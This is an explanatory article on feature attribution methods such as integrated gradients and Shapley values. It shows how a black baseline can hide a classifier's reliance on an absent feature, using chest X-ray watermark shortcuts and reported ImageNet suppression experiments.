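# When a model relies on what is missing: absence-based predictions and the baseline problem in feature attribution

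## Absence as evidence, and how attribution compares an input with a baseline

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output on a particular input by scoring how much each input feature (such as a pixel, a word, or a table entry) contributed to it. For images, people usually view the scores as a map over the picture, with brighter areas for higher scores. Many of these methods compute the scores by comparing the input with a baseline, a second input that stands for "no information". A common baseline for images is a plain black picture. This comparison works reasonably well when a model relies on something in the image, but much less well when it relies on something being absent.

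Suppose a neural network trains on chest X-rays from two hospitals. One is a specialist centre where nearly every patient is ill, and its machines print a small watermark in the top-left corner of each image. The other is a general hospital with mostly healthy patients and no watermark. The network can label most images correctly without using the lungs, by classifying images with a watermark as ill and those without one as healthy. If it does, its evidence for "healthy" is the absence of a watermark. This example is a variant of one in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021), where a cancer centre stamps the time on its images.

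Real X-rays carry traces like this. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled images from hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia, including 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% at the US National Institutes of Health. Technicians also place a metal token in the corner of the field of view, often in a way peculiar to the site, so a network can use the token to identify the hospital and the hospital to predict the disease. Zech and colleagues also warned of a more dangerous case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest tube, so the tube and the disease often appear together in training images. A network that relies on the tube could miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient because doctors have not yet inserted one.

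That warning dates from 2018, but the problem persists in newer models. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found signs of a chest-drain shortcut in a model that combines X-rays with medical text, although some of their drain labels were wrong. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model that, when prompted to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, relied on a concept labeled "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and ECG leads. Wires are visible features, and it would take an intervention to determine whether their absence also raises such a model's score for "normal".

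### Reliance on absence

A model shows absence-based reliance when its score for a class is higher because some object or mark is not in the input. A researcher can test for this by adding the watermark to an unmarked X-ray, changing nothing else, and rerunning the network. If the score for "healthy" falls, the model was using the watermark's absence as evidence. Comparing ordinary marked and unmarked images can't isolate this effect, because the patients differ too. The unmarked images mostly show healthier lungs, so a model that judged only the lungs would also score them higher.

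Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, apply the same kind of definition to single neurons inside a network. They also point out that the intervention is never quite clean in natural images, because removing an object means filling the hole with something else, which may also affect the model. Similarly, pasting in a mark covers whatever was there before. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, exchanged the left/right markers of COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays. As a control, they exchanged random patches of the same size, which separates the effect of the marker from the effect of cutting and pasting.

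Relying on absence can be reasonable. A doctor rules out a disease partly from symptoms the patient doesn't have, and a dog-breed classifier can use the lack of spaniel features as evidence for a setter. The watermark network's reliance on absence is a flaw because a watermark has nothing to do with lungs.

### An absent object, a dark patch and a default answer

An attribution map can look equally dark in the corner in three different situations. The mark may be absent, and the network may use its absence as evidence. The corner may contain something visible that has the same colour as the baseline. Or the network may answer "healthy" by default because nothing triggered the other class.

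A dark patch in a picture is a feature that is present, not one that is missing. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows an attribution map for a photograph of a killer whale in which the whale's black parts are not highlighted, because the baseline was also black. The watermark case can be hard to distinguish from this one, since the corner of an X-ray is often black and a network might be using the blackness itself. One test is to fill the corner with plain grey and, on a fresh copy, paste in the watermark. If the "healthy" score falls only for the watermark, this suggests that the network relies on the mark's absence. If the score falls for both, the network may be relying on the black patch or reacting against pasted patches in general, so several different fills are better than one.

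In medical data, the sign of disease is sometimes something missing. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pressure recordings of the oesophagus, where low values can mean that the normal muscle contractions did not happen. The region that shows the disease then matches an all-zero baseline.

The default answer is harder to spot, so the example below gives numbers for two invented networks. A typical classifier computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. The watermark lowers the "healthy" score in the suppression network and raises the "ill" score in the default network.

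| Network | Corner of the image | Score for "healthy" | Score for "ill" | Probability of "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | no mark | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Suppression | watermark | −1 | 0 | 27% |
| Default | no mark | 1 | −1 | 88% |
| Default | watermark | 1 | 2 | 27% |

Anyone who sees only the probabilities can't tell these networks apart. In the strict sense, only the suppression network shows absence-based reliance in its "healthy" score, which drops from 2 to −1 when the mark is added. The default network's "healthy" score stays at 1 whatever is in the corner. Both networks affect patients in the same way, so an auditor should worry about both, but the dependence appears in different scores. An attribution for the default network's raw "healthy" score would correctly assign nothing to the corner, because the mark affects only the "ill" score. The probability and the gap between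 the two scores depend on the mark in both networks. Whether an attribution map of either one shows that dependence depends largely on the baseline.

### Compared with what?

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution relative to a baseline. For a network F, an input x with n features and a baseline x′, an attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to the prediction F(x), relative to x′. A positive aᵢ means that the feature raised the output, and a negative aᵢ means that it lowered the output. A score near zero is usually taken to mean that the feature did not influence the output, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* explains, but this reading is unreliable when a model relies on the absence of a mark.

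Attribution uses a baseline x′ because contribution, like blame, makes sense only in comparison with an alternative. Someone who blames a late train for a missed meeting is comparing the day with one on which the train ran on time. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by pointing out that when people blame a cause, they imagine things without it.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, interpret attributions as answers to contrastive questions of the form "why this output rather than the output for that reference input?" Changing the reference input therefore changes the question. For an unmarked X-ray, one could ask why the network gives 88% rather than its output for a black image, or rather than its output for the same X-ray with a watermark. Only the second question involves the watermark. Some methods compare with the model's average output instead. *Problems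 with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects that there may be no possible input with that output, in which case nobody who understood the situation would have expected it.

Newer methods still require choosing a baseline. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that researchers should report the baseline along with the map. They also distinguish attribution from causal analysis, which examines how the prediction changes when someone intervenes on a feature. Attribution scores are causal only under further assumptions, so a map cannot replace pasting in the watermark and checking the model's score.

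A baseline is meant to represent a feature that is missing, either because it is absent or because its value is unknown. Missingness is clear in game theory, where several attribution methods originated, because a player either joins a coalition or stays out. But a network needs a number for every pixel, so a missing pixel must be given a number too. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition, since it contains no objects, and a vector of zeros for text. However, the chosen number can have a meaning of its own. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input, where a baseline of zero would represent a fatal blood sugar level rather than a missing value.

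In feature attribution, a missing feature is a pixel about which the model has no information. But the absence of a watermark is information, because the corner pixels of an unmarked X-ray still have values, from which the network can detect that there is no mark. A black image also has an unmarked corner, so using it as a neutral baseline may give the watermark network the same evidence that leads it to predict "healthy".

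### Following a path, or replacing features

Methods that use a baseline mostly work in one of two ways. A path method starts at the baseline and moves to the input in small steps, for instance by fading the X-ray in from black. At each step it measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and it accumulates these sensitivities. The best-known path method, Sundararajan and colleagues' integrated gradients, follows a straight path and multiplies each pixel's accumulated sensitivity by the difference between the pixel's input and baseline values.

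A removal method replaces features and records what happens to the output. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 methods of this kind. Occlusion, about the simplest, overwrites one region at a time with zeros and notes the change. LIME blanks many combinations of regions and fits a simple additive model to the results. SHAP gives each feature a weighted average of the difference it makes when it joins the various combinations of other features. (The weights come from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players.)

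Covert and colleagues trace the logic of removal to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance and attributes the difference in outcome to that circumstance. They call this reasoning subtractive because it involves imagining that something present has been removed. Explaining the watermark network requires adding something absent instead, because blanking the corner of an unmarked X-ray usually just replaces one unmarked corner with another.

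Many methods also assume that blanking a feature removes information without adding any. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) disputes this, because blanked images often fall outside the range of the training data and can distort the predictions used to compute the scores.

Integrated gradients and SHAP share a property called completeness: the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

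### What the auditor loses

Suppose a hospital hires an auditor to check the watermark network before doctors use it. If she already suspected the watermark, she wouldn't need a map, because she could compare the network's outputs on pairs of images with and without the mark. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, nobody can realistically list every artefact in advance. The map is meant to reveal the artefacts nobody thought of, so that the auditor can inspect the bright areas and decide whether they make medical sense. This works only if the map doesn't miss features that influence the model.

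If she is instead given unmarked X-rays that the network called healthy, and the maps highlight the ribs and lungs but not the corner, she has no reason to suspect the corner and never makes the pairs that would expose the fault. She may still find the mark on images from the specialist centre, where it is visible and a map for "ill" can highlight it. But she is then likely to describe the fault as false alarms on marked images. The greater danger is to an ill patient who is X-rayed at the general hospital, gets no watermark and is sent home. If all the images in the audit come from the general hospital, no map can highlight the mark, because none of the images has it.

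Researchers disagree about whether a good attribution map should highlight an empty corner. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* includes in its definition of a baseline the requirement that missing features should not come out as important. Zhou and colleagues disagree when the missing feature is a mark. They imagine a dataset in which positive images have a watermark on the top edge and negative images have one on the bottom edge. A model may classify an image as negative because its top edge is bare, and they argue that attribution to the bare edge is then correct. Leaving missing features dark makes sense if a map is meant to show what the input adds to a blank. But an auditor wants to know where changing the image would change the diagnosis, and for the watermark network one such place is the top-left corner.

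## How a network turns a missing object into a higher score

A neural network receives only an image's pixels, with no separate input listing what is missing. For a watermark's absence to raise the "healthy" score, some part of the network has to detect watermarks and lower the score when one is present. An unmarked X-ray then scores higher because nothing has lowered its score.

Hesse and colleagues call this an encoded absence. They define it for any neuron in a network, including the outputs. Neuron j in layer l encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of an input x, if

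fⱼ⁽ˡ⁾([x, C = 1]) < fⱼ⁽ˡ⁾([x, C = 0])

Here fⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ is the function that computes the neuron's activation (the number it passes on) from the input. C is 1 when the concept is in the input and 0 when it isn't, and x is everything else in the input. The inequality means that adding the concept while keeping x the same lowers the activation. For the "healthy" score of the suppression network described earlier, the concept is the watermark and the inequality is −1 < 2.

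### Building the neuron

A typical neuron multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. One common activation function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

Suppose a neuron in the previous layer outputs 1 when there is a watermark and 0 when there isn't. A second neuron can receive this signal with a negative weight, say −3, so a watermark lowers its sum. If the second neuron uses a ReLU, it also needs what Hesse and colleagues call a positive potential, a source of activation that keeps the neuron on until the concept suppresses it. Otherwise, the sum would be 0 without the watermark and −3 with it, and the neuron would output 0 both times. With a bias of 2, the sum is 2 without the watermark and −1 with it, so the neuron outputs 2 and 0 respectively.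 If the next layer gives this neuron a positive weight towards "healthy", unmarked X-rays get a higher "healthy" score.

The idea that a unit can respond to a missing input is about as old as artificial neurons. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) describes how the model neurons of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts compute the logical operation NOT. A unit receives constant excitation and an inhibitory input, so it is active unless the input blocks it.

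The positive potential can also come from another feature or from an average over the previous layer. The table gives the sums before the ReLU for three invented neurons, each with a weight of −3 from the watermark detector. The lung detector outputs 1 for a chest X-ray. The average is over ten neurons, including the watermark detector. Five output 1 for an unmarked X-ray, and none do for an empty image.

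| Source of positive potential | X-ray, no mark | X-ray, watermark | Empty image, no mark | Empty image, watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Lung detector, weight 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Average of ten neurons, weight 4 | 2 | −0.6 | 0 | −2.6 |

When the watermark appears on the X-ray, all three neurons' outputs after the ReLU drop from 2 to 0. On the empty image, only the output of the neuron with the bias drops, because the other two output 0 with or without the watermark. The lung version computes "lungs and no watermark", which is why the definition includes the context x. Hesse and colleagues expect the positive potential to be fairly stable in photographs, which contain many features. It could fail more often in tables with many empty entries, although a table may have a column that records the absence.

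### Doing without the negative weight or the positive potential

Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, proved that a network is monotone if all its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease, which means that raising an input can't lower any output, whatever the biases are. If the layers after a watermark detector had only non-negative weights and activation functions of this kind, switching the detector on could never lower the "healthy" score.

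A monotone network can't compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two features is present, because the output has to rise when the first feature appears and fall when the second joins it. Changing the sign of a single weight in a small network is enough to let it compute XOR.

The proof assumes that each activation function acts on one neuron at a time. Normalisation breaks this assumption because it rescales each neuron's output according to the outputs of other neurons. Suppose two detectors each output 2, a watermark detector outputs 0, and the layer divides every output by the total. A neuron that adds the shares of the first two detectors gets 2/4 + 2/4 = 1. If a watermark makes its detector output 4, the neuron gets 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. The watermark halves the neuron's activation even though the neuron has no negative weights and no connection to the watermark detector.

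A neuron doesn't need the positive potential if its activation function lets negative values through. A neuron with no bias and a weight of −3 from the watermark detector has a sum of 0 without the watermark and −3 with it. Tanh, which squeezes sums into the range from −1 to 1, turns these into 0 and about −1. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to 0, gives 0 and −0.3 if it shrinks them to a tenth. Both outputs are higher without the watermark, so both neurons satisfy the definition.

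The drawback for a researcher is that an activation's sign becomes ambiguous. A network could use strongly negative activations to represent either the presence or the absence of a watermark, and correct for the choice with the weights in the next layer. Hesse and colleagues leave identifying such cases to future work. The original construction also works for GELU and Swish, because they are smooth versions of ReLU.

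A concept may also be spread over many neurons rather than one. The definition then applies to a direction in the layer, meaning a fixed weighted sum of its neurons' activations, and requires the concept to lower that sum.

### How training can produce it

Standard classifier training tends to create these negative weights. For each training image, the usual loss function (cross-entropy) pushes down the score of every wrong class in proportion to the probability the network currently gives that class. If a half-trained network gives a photograph of a spaniel a 30% probability of "setter" and a 0.1% probability of "truck", training pushes the setter score down 300 times as hard as the truck score. Over many spaniel photographs, this should build up negative weights from spaniel features to "setter", and much weaker ones to "truck".

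Nearly every watermarked image has the label "ill", so training on these images similarly lowers the "healthy" score and raises the "ill" score, by the same amount when there are only two classes. A trained network would therefore probably be a mixture of the suppression network and the default network. The tiny network that Hesse and colleagues trained to detect a green pixel did learn roughly mirrored weights for its two outputs.

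### Pasting patches into photographs

The first evidence from realistic image models came from the weights of InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied in *Zoom In*. Its curve detectors had positive weights from earlier detectors of similarly oriented curves and negative weights from detectors of curves facing the opposite way. In later layers, the network had separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, which inhibited each other over three layers. Olah and colleagues worked out these circuits by hand, and a few circuits can't show how common the pattern is.

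Looking at activations alone would miss it. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) points out that ReLU keeps activations from going below zero, while a unit's contribution to the output can have either sign. In ResNet-50, another convolutional classifier, positive and negative contributions were closely correlated within each channel in the early layers and became less so in later ones. (A channel is a set of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the image.)

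Hesse and colleagues tested suppression on a much larger scale. They used three networks trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes: the convolutional networks VGG19 and ResNet-50, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most. They also slid a window of 48 by 48 pixels, about 5% of a standard input, over the images to find the eight patches that activated the channel least. Then they pasted one of these patches into a random corner of each of the 100 images and measured the activation again.

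| Classifier | Mean activation, no patch | With a random patch | With a least activating patch | With a most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The random patches are a control for the pasting itself, which hides part of the photograph and adds sharp edges. In VGG19, random patches lower the mean activation by about 10%, whereas the least activating patches lower it by about 68%. The difference must come from what is in the patches. Larger patches have a larger effect. At 64 by 64 pixels, the least activating patches lower the mean in VGG19 to −0.38, compared with 2.41 for random ones.

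The transformer's numbers are harder to interpret. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares, represents each one by a token, and makes its prediction from an extra token that summarises the image. This summary token hardly reacted to the patches, so Hesse and colleagues used the lowest activation among the tokens instead. That minimum can drop because the pasted square has a low activation, even if the rest of the image is unaffected. So the result for ViT-B/16 is weaker evidence than the other two, especially about predictions.

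The effect also varies with depth. In the first of ResNet-50's four blocks, the least activating patches reduced the mean from 0.08 to 0.02, while random ones reduced it to 0.07. In the second block, the least activating patches reduced it only from 0.47 to 0.38. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the middle layers mostly build features from things that are present, and that ruling things out becomes useful again near the end of the network.

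### From activations to predictions

A lower activation doesn't necessarily change the network's answer. Hesse and colleagues measured ResNet-50's channels just before the network adds the signal from a shortcut connection. They think the effect could be larger after this addition. It could also be smaller, because ResNet-50 then applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

They therefore ran another experiment on the ImageNet validation images that ResNet-50 classified correctly. For each image, they found the channel that mattered most to the prediction and pasted the eight patches that activated that channel least along the border. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. Absence probably doesn't explain most of that gap, since a patch showing another animal is also visible evidence for that animal. When they allowed the patches to lower neurons'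 activations but not raise them, the prediction changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

The last comparison is the best evidence that suppression alone can change what an ImageNet model predicts. The effect is modest, although choosing patches for only one channel probably understates it.

### Why "NOT" labels did not find the suppression

An earlier method already seemed to identify absences. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) described neurons by logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". For each neuron, Mu and Andreas marked the places in a set of labelled images where its activation was in its top 0.5%, then searched for the formula that best matched those places. They judged 88 of 128 sampled neurons from a scene classifier to have a meaningful explanation, and 10 of those 88 had the form "this AND NOT that".

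Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches containing the concept that follows the NOT, and the mean activation was almost the same as with random patches. On the channels for which the method found such a concept, it was 2.53 in VGG19 with a random patch and 2.51 with the NOT patch. In ResNet-50 it was 0.15 with both.

The method scores a formula by dividing the area where the neuron is active and the formula is true by the area where at least one of the two holds. Suppose water covers 100 pixels, 40 of them blue, and a neuron is strongly active on the other 60. The formula "water" scores 60/100 = 0.6, and "water AND NOT blue" scores 60/60 = 1. The search will rank the second formula higher even if blue has no effect on the neuron beyond failing to activate it. Because the method treats all activations below the top 0.5% alike, it can't distinguish a neuron that is unaffected by blue from one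 that blue suppresses. The formulas may still correctly describe where a neuron is active, which is what Mu and Andreas wanted to know.

### Similar dog breeds

To see what the suppression might be for, Hesse and colleagues looked at channels in ResNet-50 that contribute at least 5% of the total attribution for some class. For each channel, they compared the patches from that class that activate it most with the patches from all of ImageNet that activate it least. Several channels responded to parts of one animal and were suppressed by parts of a similar one. One, for example, responded to Border Collies and was suppressed by Leonbergers, another dog breed. Such a channel could help when a Border Collie's snout is partly hidden, because the absence of Leonberger features would still raise the Border Collie score.

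We would expect this if training pushes hardest against the classes a network confuses, but the evidence is qualitative. Hesse and colleagues show three channels, and for each they picked three of eight candidate patches by hand to make the pictures easier to interpret. The full sets also contain other concepts. As a check, they had ResNet-50 classify the suppressing patches, and it assigned at least one patch in each of the three groups to a related class.

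They argue that the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence because ImageNet has so many pairs of classes. That argument is weaker than it sounds for dogs, because roughly a tenth of the classes are dog breeds, so a patch chosen at random has a fair chance of showing one. It would be much more convincing to count how often the suppressing class is a close relative across all the channels, and compare that with how often it would happen by chance.

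### Does every suppressing pattern count as an absence?

Nearly any neuron encodes the absence of some concept under this definition. If a neuron has negative weights, some input pattern usually lowers its activation, and Hesse and colleagues say that a concept needn't make sense to a person. Formally, a concept can be any family of input patterns with a common effect on the neuron, and people add names like "dog snout" afterwards. A sceptic could reply that "this channel encodes the absence of Leonbergers" is just a grander way of saying that Leonbergers lower the channel's activation.

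Hesse and colleagues conclude that most channels encode absences, because the least activating patches had a statistically significant effect, compared with random ones, on all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. But they chose the most suppressive patches out of an enormous number, so almost any channel whose activation varies enough would pass this test. The result shows that suppression is widespread and that patterns found in one image still suppress a channel in another, but not that most channels are useful for detecting the absence of a recognisable object.

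The definition is much stricter when someone names the concept first. For example, the claim that adding a particular hospital's watermark lowers the "healthy" score could easily be false, and auditors need to test claims like it.

Even then, the inequality can hold for the wrong reason. A pasted watermark also covers the black corner, so the activation of a neuron that responds to the blackness would drop too. In principle the definition excludes this by requiring x to stay the same, but no real image meets that condition exactly. Hesse and colleagues list the fixed context among their idealisations and say it didn't affect their findings. That seems reasonable for averages over many images and random corners, because the random patches cover just as much of the picture, but it is less safe for a particular mark in a particular place.

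Absence could also be defined more narrowly, so that an object counts as missing only if something mentions it. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) studied models that answer questions about images. Each image came with two yes-or-no questions, one of which included a word for something not in the picture. A particular group of neurons responded differently to such words than to words for things in the picture, while other neurons barely changed. The question names the absent object, so it is clear which object is missing. But this definition would exclude the watermark network, which receives only an X-ray and no question.

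## Why an input equal to the baseline receives no credit

Integrated gradients multiplies the model's accumulated sensitivity to a feature by the difference between the feature's input and baseline values, so a feature with the same value in both gets a score of zero, however strongly the model depends on it. If the baseline is black, the black corner of an unmarked X-ray therefore gets no credit, even if the network predicts "healthy" only because the corner has no watermark.

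### The formula

For a network F, an input x and a baseline x′, Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution to feature i as

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the expression x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. At α = 0.5, it is an equal blend of the two. With a black baseline, the blends are dimmer copies of the X-ray.

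The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ measures how fast the output changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. The integral averages this gradient over the path. In practice, a program averages over a limited number of blends, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 are usually enough to get within 5% of the exact value.

The method averages over the path because the gradient at the input alone can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x has raised the output from 0 to 1. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2, the difference between the input and the baseline, gives the correct attribution of 1. Real networks flatten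 in the same way. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, an image classifier's score for the correct class rises quickly near the black baseline and then barely changes along the rest of the path.

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) comes from the chain rule. As α goes from 0 to 1, feature i moves from x′ᵢ to xᵢ at a constant speed of xᵢ − x′ᵢ. It changes the output at a rate equal to this speed times the gradient. Adding up these changes over the path and all the features gives F(x) − F(x′), which is why integrated gradients satisfies completeness. A feature with the same value at both ends never moves, so it accounts for none of the change.

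Taking a different path from the baseline to the input doesn't help. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a family of path methods in which each feature may change at a varying rate but never reverses direction. A feature that starts and ends at the same value must therefore stay constant along the path, so all of these methods give it zero credit.

A pixel that nearly equals the baseline receives little credit. With a black baseline, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a pixel with a value of 0.02 gets only 2% of its average gradient as credit.

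### A worked example

Suppose a model's score for "unmarked" is s = b − m, where b is 1 if the image shows a body and 0 if it is empty, and m is 1 if there is a mark and 0 if there isn't. A body raises the score and a mark lowers it. If we write each image as (b, m), an unmarked X-ray is (1, 0) and scores 1, while a marked one is (1, 1) and scores 0.

The gradient is 1 for b and −1 for m everywhere, so the averages over the path are also 1 and −1. For the unmarked X-ray and a black baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are:

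- body: (1 − 0) × 1 = 1
- mark: (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0

The attributions sum to 1, the score of the input minus the score of the baseline, so completeness holds, but the body receives all the credit. The table shows the same calculation for a white baseline of (1, 1) and a grey one of (0.5, 0.5), and for a marked X-ray.

| Input | Baseline | Credit to body | Credit to mark | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
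| Unmarked, s = 1 | black | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unmarked, s = 1 | white | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unmarked, s = 1 | grey | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Marked, s = 0 | black | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Marked, s = 0 | white | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marked, s = 0 | grey | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The model is the same in every row. For the unmarked X-ray, the black baseline gives all the credit to the body. The white baseline gives it all to the missing mark, because that baseline contains the mark (m = 1). In practice white is less reliable, since a real watermark has a shape that a plain white image doesn't contain. The grey baseline contains half a mark and splits the credit.

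With the black baseline, the model's dependence on the mark shows up only in the marked X-ray, as an attribution of −1. Even there, a reader could not tell from a map of absolute values that the mark lowers the score, because the body and the mark would be equally bright. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots absolute values, which is a common choice.

The white baseline, by contrast, credits the mark when it is missing but not when it is present. So no baseline in the table is best for both images, and switching from black to white only changes in which images the attribution misses the model's dependence on the mark.

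Hesse and colleagues write that attribution methods highlight only features present in the input "by construction". This fits the usual case, where both the input and the baseline lack the mark. The second row of the table is a counterexample, since the missing mark gets all the credit.

### The same zero in other methods

Shapley values also give zero credit to an input equal to the baseline, without using gradients. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) defines a version called Baseline Shapley, in which a missing feature takes its baseline value. The method starts from the baseline and switches features to their input values one at a time. Each feature's credit is the change in the output when it switches, averaged over all orders.

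If a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, switching it can't change the output, so it gets zero credit regardless of the order in which features are switched. For the unmarked X-ray and the black baseline, switching the body first takes the image from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and switching the mark then leaves it at (1, 0). Switching the mark first leaves the image at (0, 0).

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give zero credit to a feature that equals its baseline value, but they can disagree about features that differ from the baseline. Take a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the first number credit for the whole output of 1, because the first number is smaller and so determines the output. Shapley values give each number half the credit, because the output stays at 0 until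 both have changed from their baseline values to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues found it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer.

When occlusion paints a black corner black, the image stays the same, so the network's output doesn't change and the corner receives no credit.

DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network's layers. Sundararajan and colleagues describe it as using "discrete gradients", meaning the change over a whole step instead of the slope at one point. DeepLIFT multiplies these by the feature's difference from the baseline, so a feature equal to its baseline again gets no credit. "Gradient times input" multiplies the gradient at the input by the feature's value. This amounts to using a baseline of zero, so a feature whose value is zero gets no credit.

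The plain gradient has no such factor. In the example it is −1 for the mark in both images, so it shows the dependence even in the unmarked X-ray. Dropping the factor from integrated gradients would leave the average gradients, which measure how sensitive the model is to each feature but do not divide up its score. For the unmarked X-ray and the black baseline, the average gradients are 1 and −1, which sum to 0, although the score rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input.

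Gradients can also fail to reflect a missing watermark. A real watermark detector usually responds only when most of the watermark is present, so making one corner pixel slightly brighter may have no effect on it. The gradient at an empty corner is then zero as well. This matters even when the corner differs from the baseline. If the corner of the X-ray is grey and the baseline is black, the difference is not zero, but none of the blends between black and grey contains a watermark. If the detector stays off along the entire path, it contributes nothing to the average gradient, so the corner gets no credit for the missing watermark, though it may get some for being grey.

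### When the baseline already contains the evidence

In the example s = b − m, at least the body gets some credit. Now suppose the score for "unmarked" is s = 1 − m. The positive potential is now a constant, such as a bias, and the model ignores the body. An unmarked X-ray scores 1. With a black baseline, the attributions are:

- body: (1 − 0) × 0 = 0
- mark: (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0

The map is completely dark, although the model gives the image a score of 1 and uses only the mark. Completeness still holds, because the black image also scores 1 and the attributions only have to sum to 1 − 1 = 0. The mark is missing from the black image too, so the effect of its absence is already included in the baseline's score, which attribution doesn't divide among the pixels.

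Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the baseline's score is near zero, so that the attributions can be read as dividing up the model's whole output and not just its difference from the baseline's score. The black image fails this check because it gets the highest possible score. To pass, a baseline needs 1 − m′ ≈ 0, so m′ must be close to 1, which means the baseline must contain the mark. If the baseline is (0, 1), an image containing only the mark, the missing mark in the unmarked X-ray gets an attribution of (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1, which is correct.

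But the second part of the advice is that the baseline should convey "a complete absence of signal". A person would choose the black image for that and would regard the mark as a signal. For this model, the two requirements conflict, because an image without a mark gets a high score and the baseline should have a low one.

The check is also less helpful when a positive score depends on another feature. For s = b − m, the black, white and grey baselines all score 0 and pass, although the black one gives the missing mark no credit. A high baseline score is therefore a good reason for suspicion, but the map may still fail to show what the model infers from an absence when the score is low.

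Classifiers with only two classes pose a further difficulty if the developer explains probabilities. The probabilities of "healthy" and "ill" sum to 100%, so a baseline with a near-zero probability of "healthy" must have a probability of "ill" near 100%. With 1,000 classes, a black image can have a low probability for nearly all of them, so the advice is easier to follow for general object recognition than for a yes-or-no diagnosis.

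### A defect or a matter of definition

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the strongest example of zero credit as a defect. A medical model takes blood sugar as an input and correctly predicts a high risk for a hypothetical patient whose level is 0. With a baseline of all zeros, blood sugar gets an importance of zero, because the baseline has the same fatal level.

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) describe a similar problem with images in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*. In their examples, maps with a zero baseline mostly fail to highlight objects made of dark pixels. They suggest that the need for a fixed baseline may be a fundamental flaw, because the baseline would have to suit every input while staying close to the data, and there may be no such image. Their method, SmoothTaylor, instead averages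 over many noisy copies of the input.

On the other view, the zero follows from the meaning of a baseline, because missing features are not supposed to come out as important. The axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues use to justify integrated gradients also allow the zero. Their sensitivity axiom requires a non-zero attribution for a feature when the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and get different outputs, so it doesn't apply to a feature that is the same in both.

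Sundararajan and Najmi even recommend giving some features zero credit on purpose. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan based on a model's prediction. An explanation is more useful to the applicant if it covers only things they can change, such as not having a high school diploma. The bank can set the baseline's age to the applicant's own, so that age gets no credit and the features the applicant can change share all of it.

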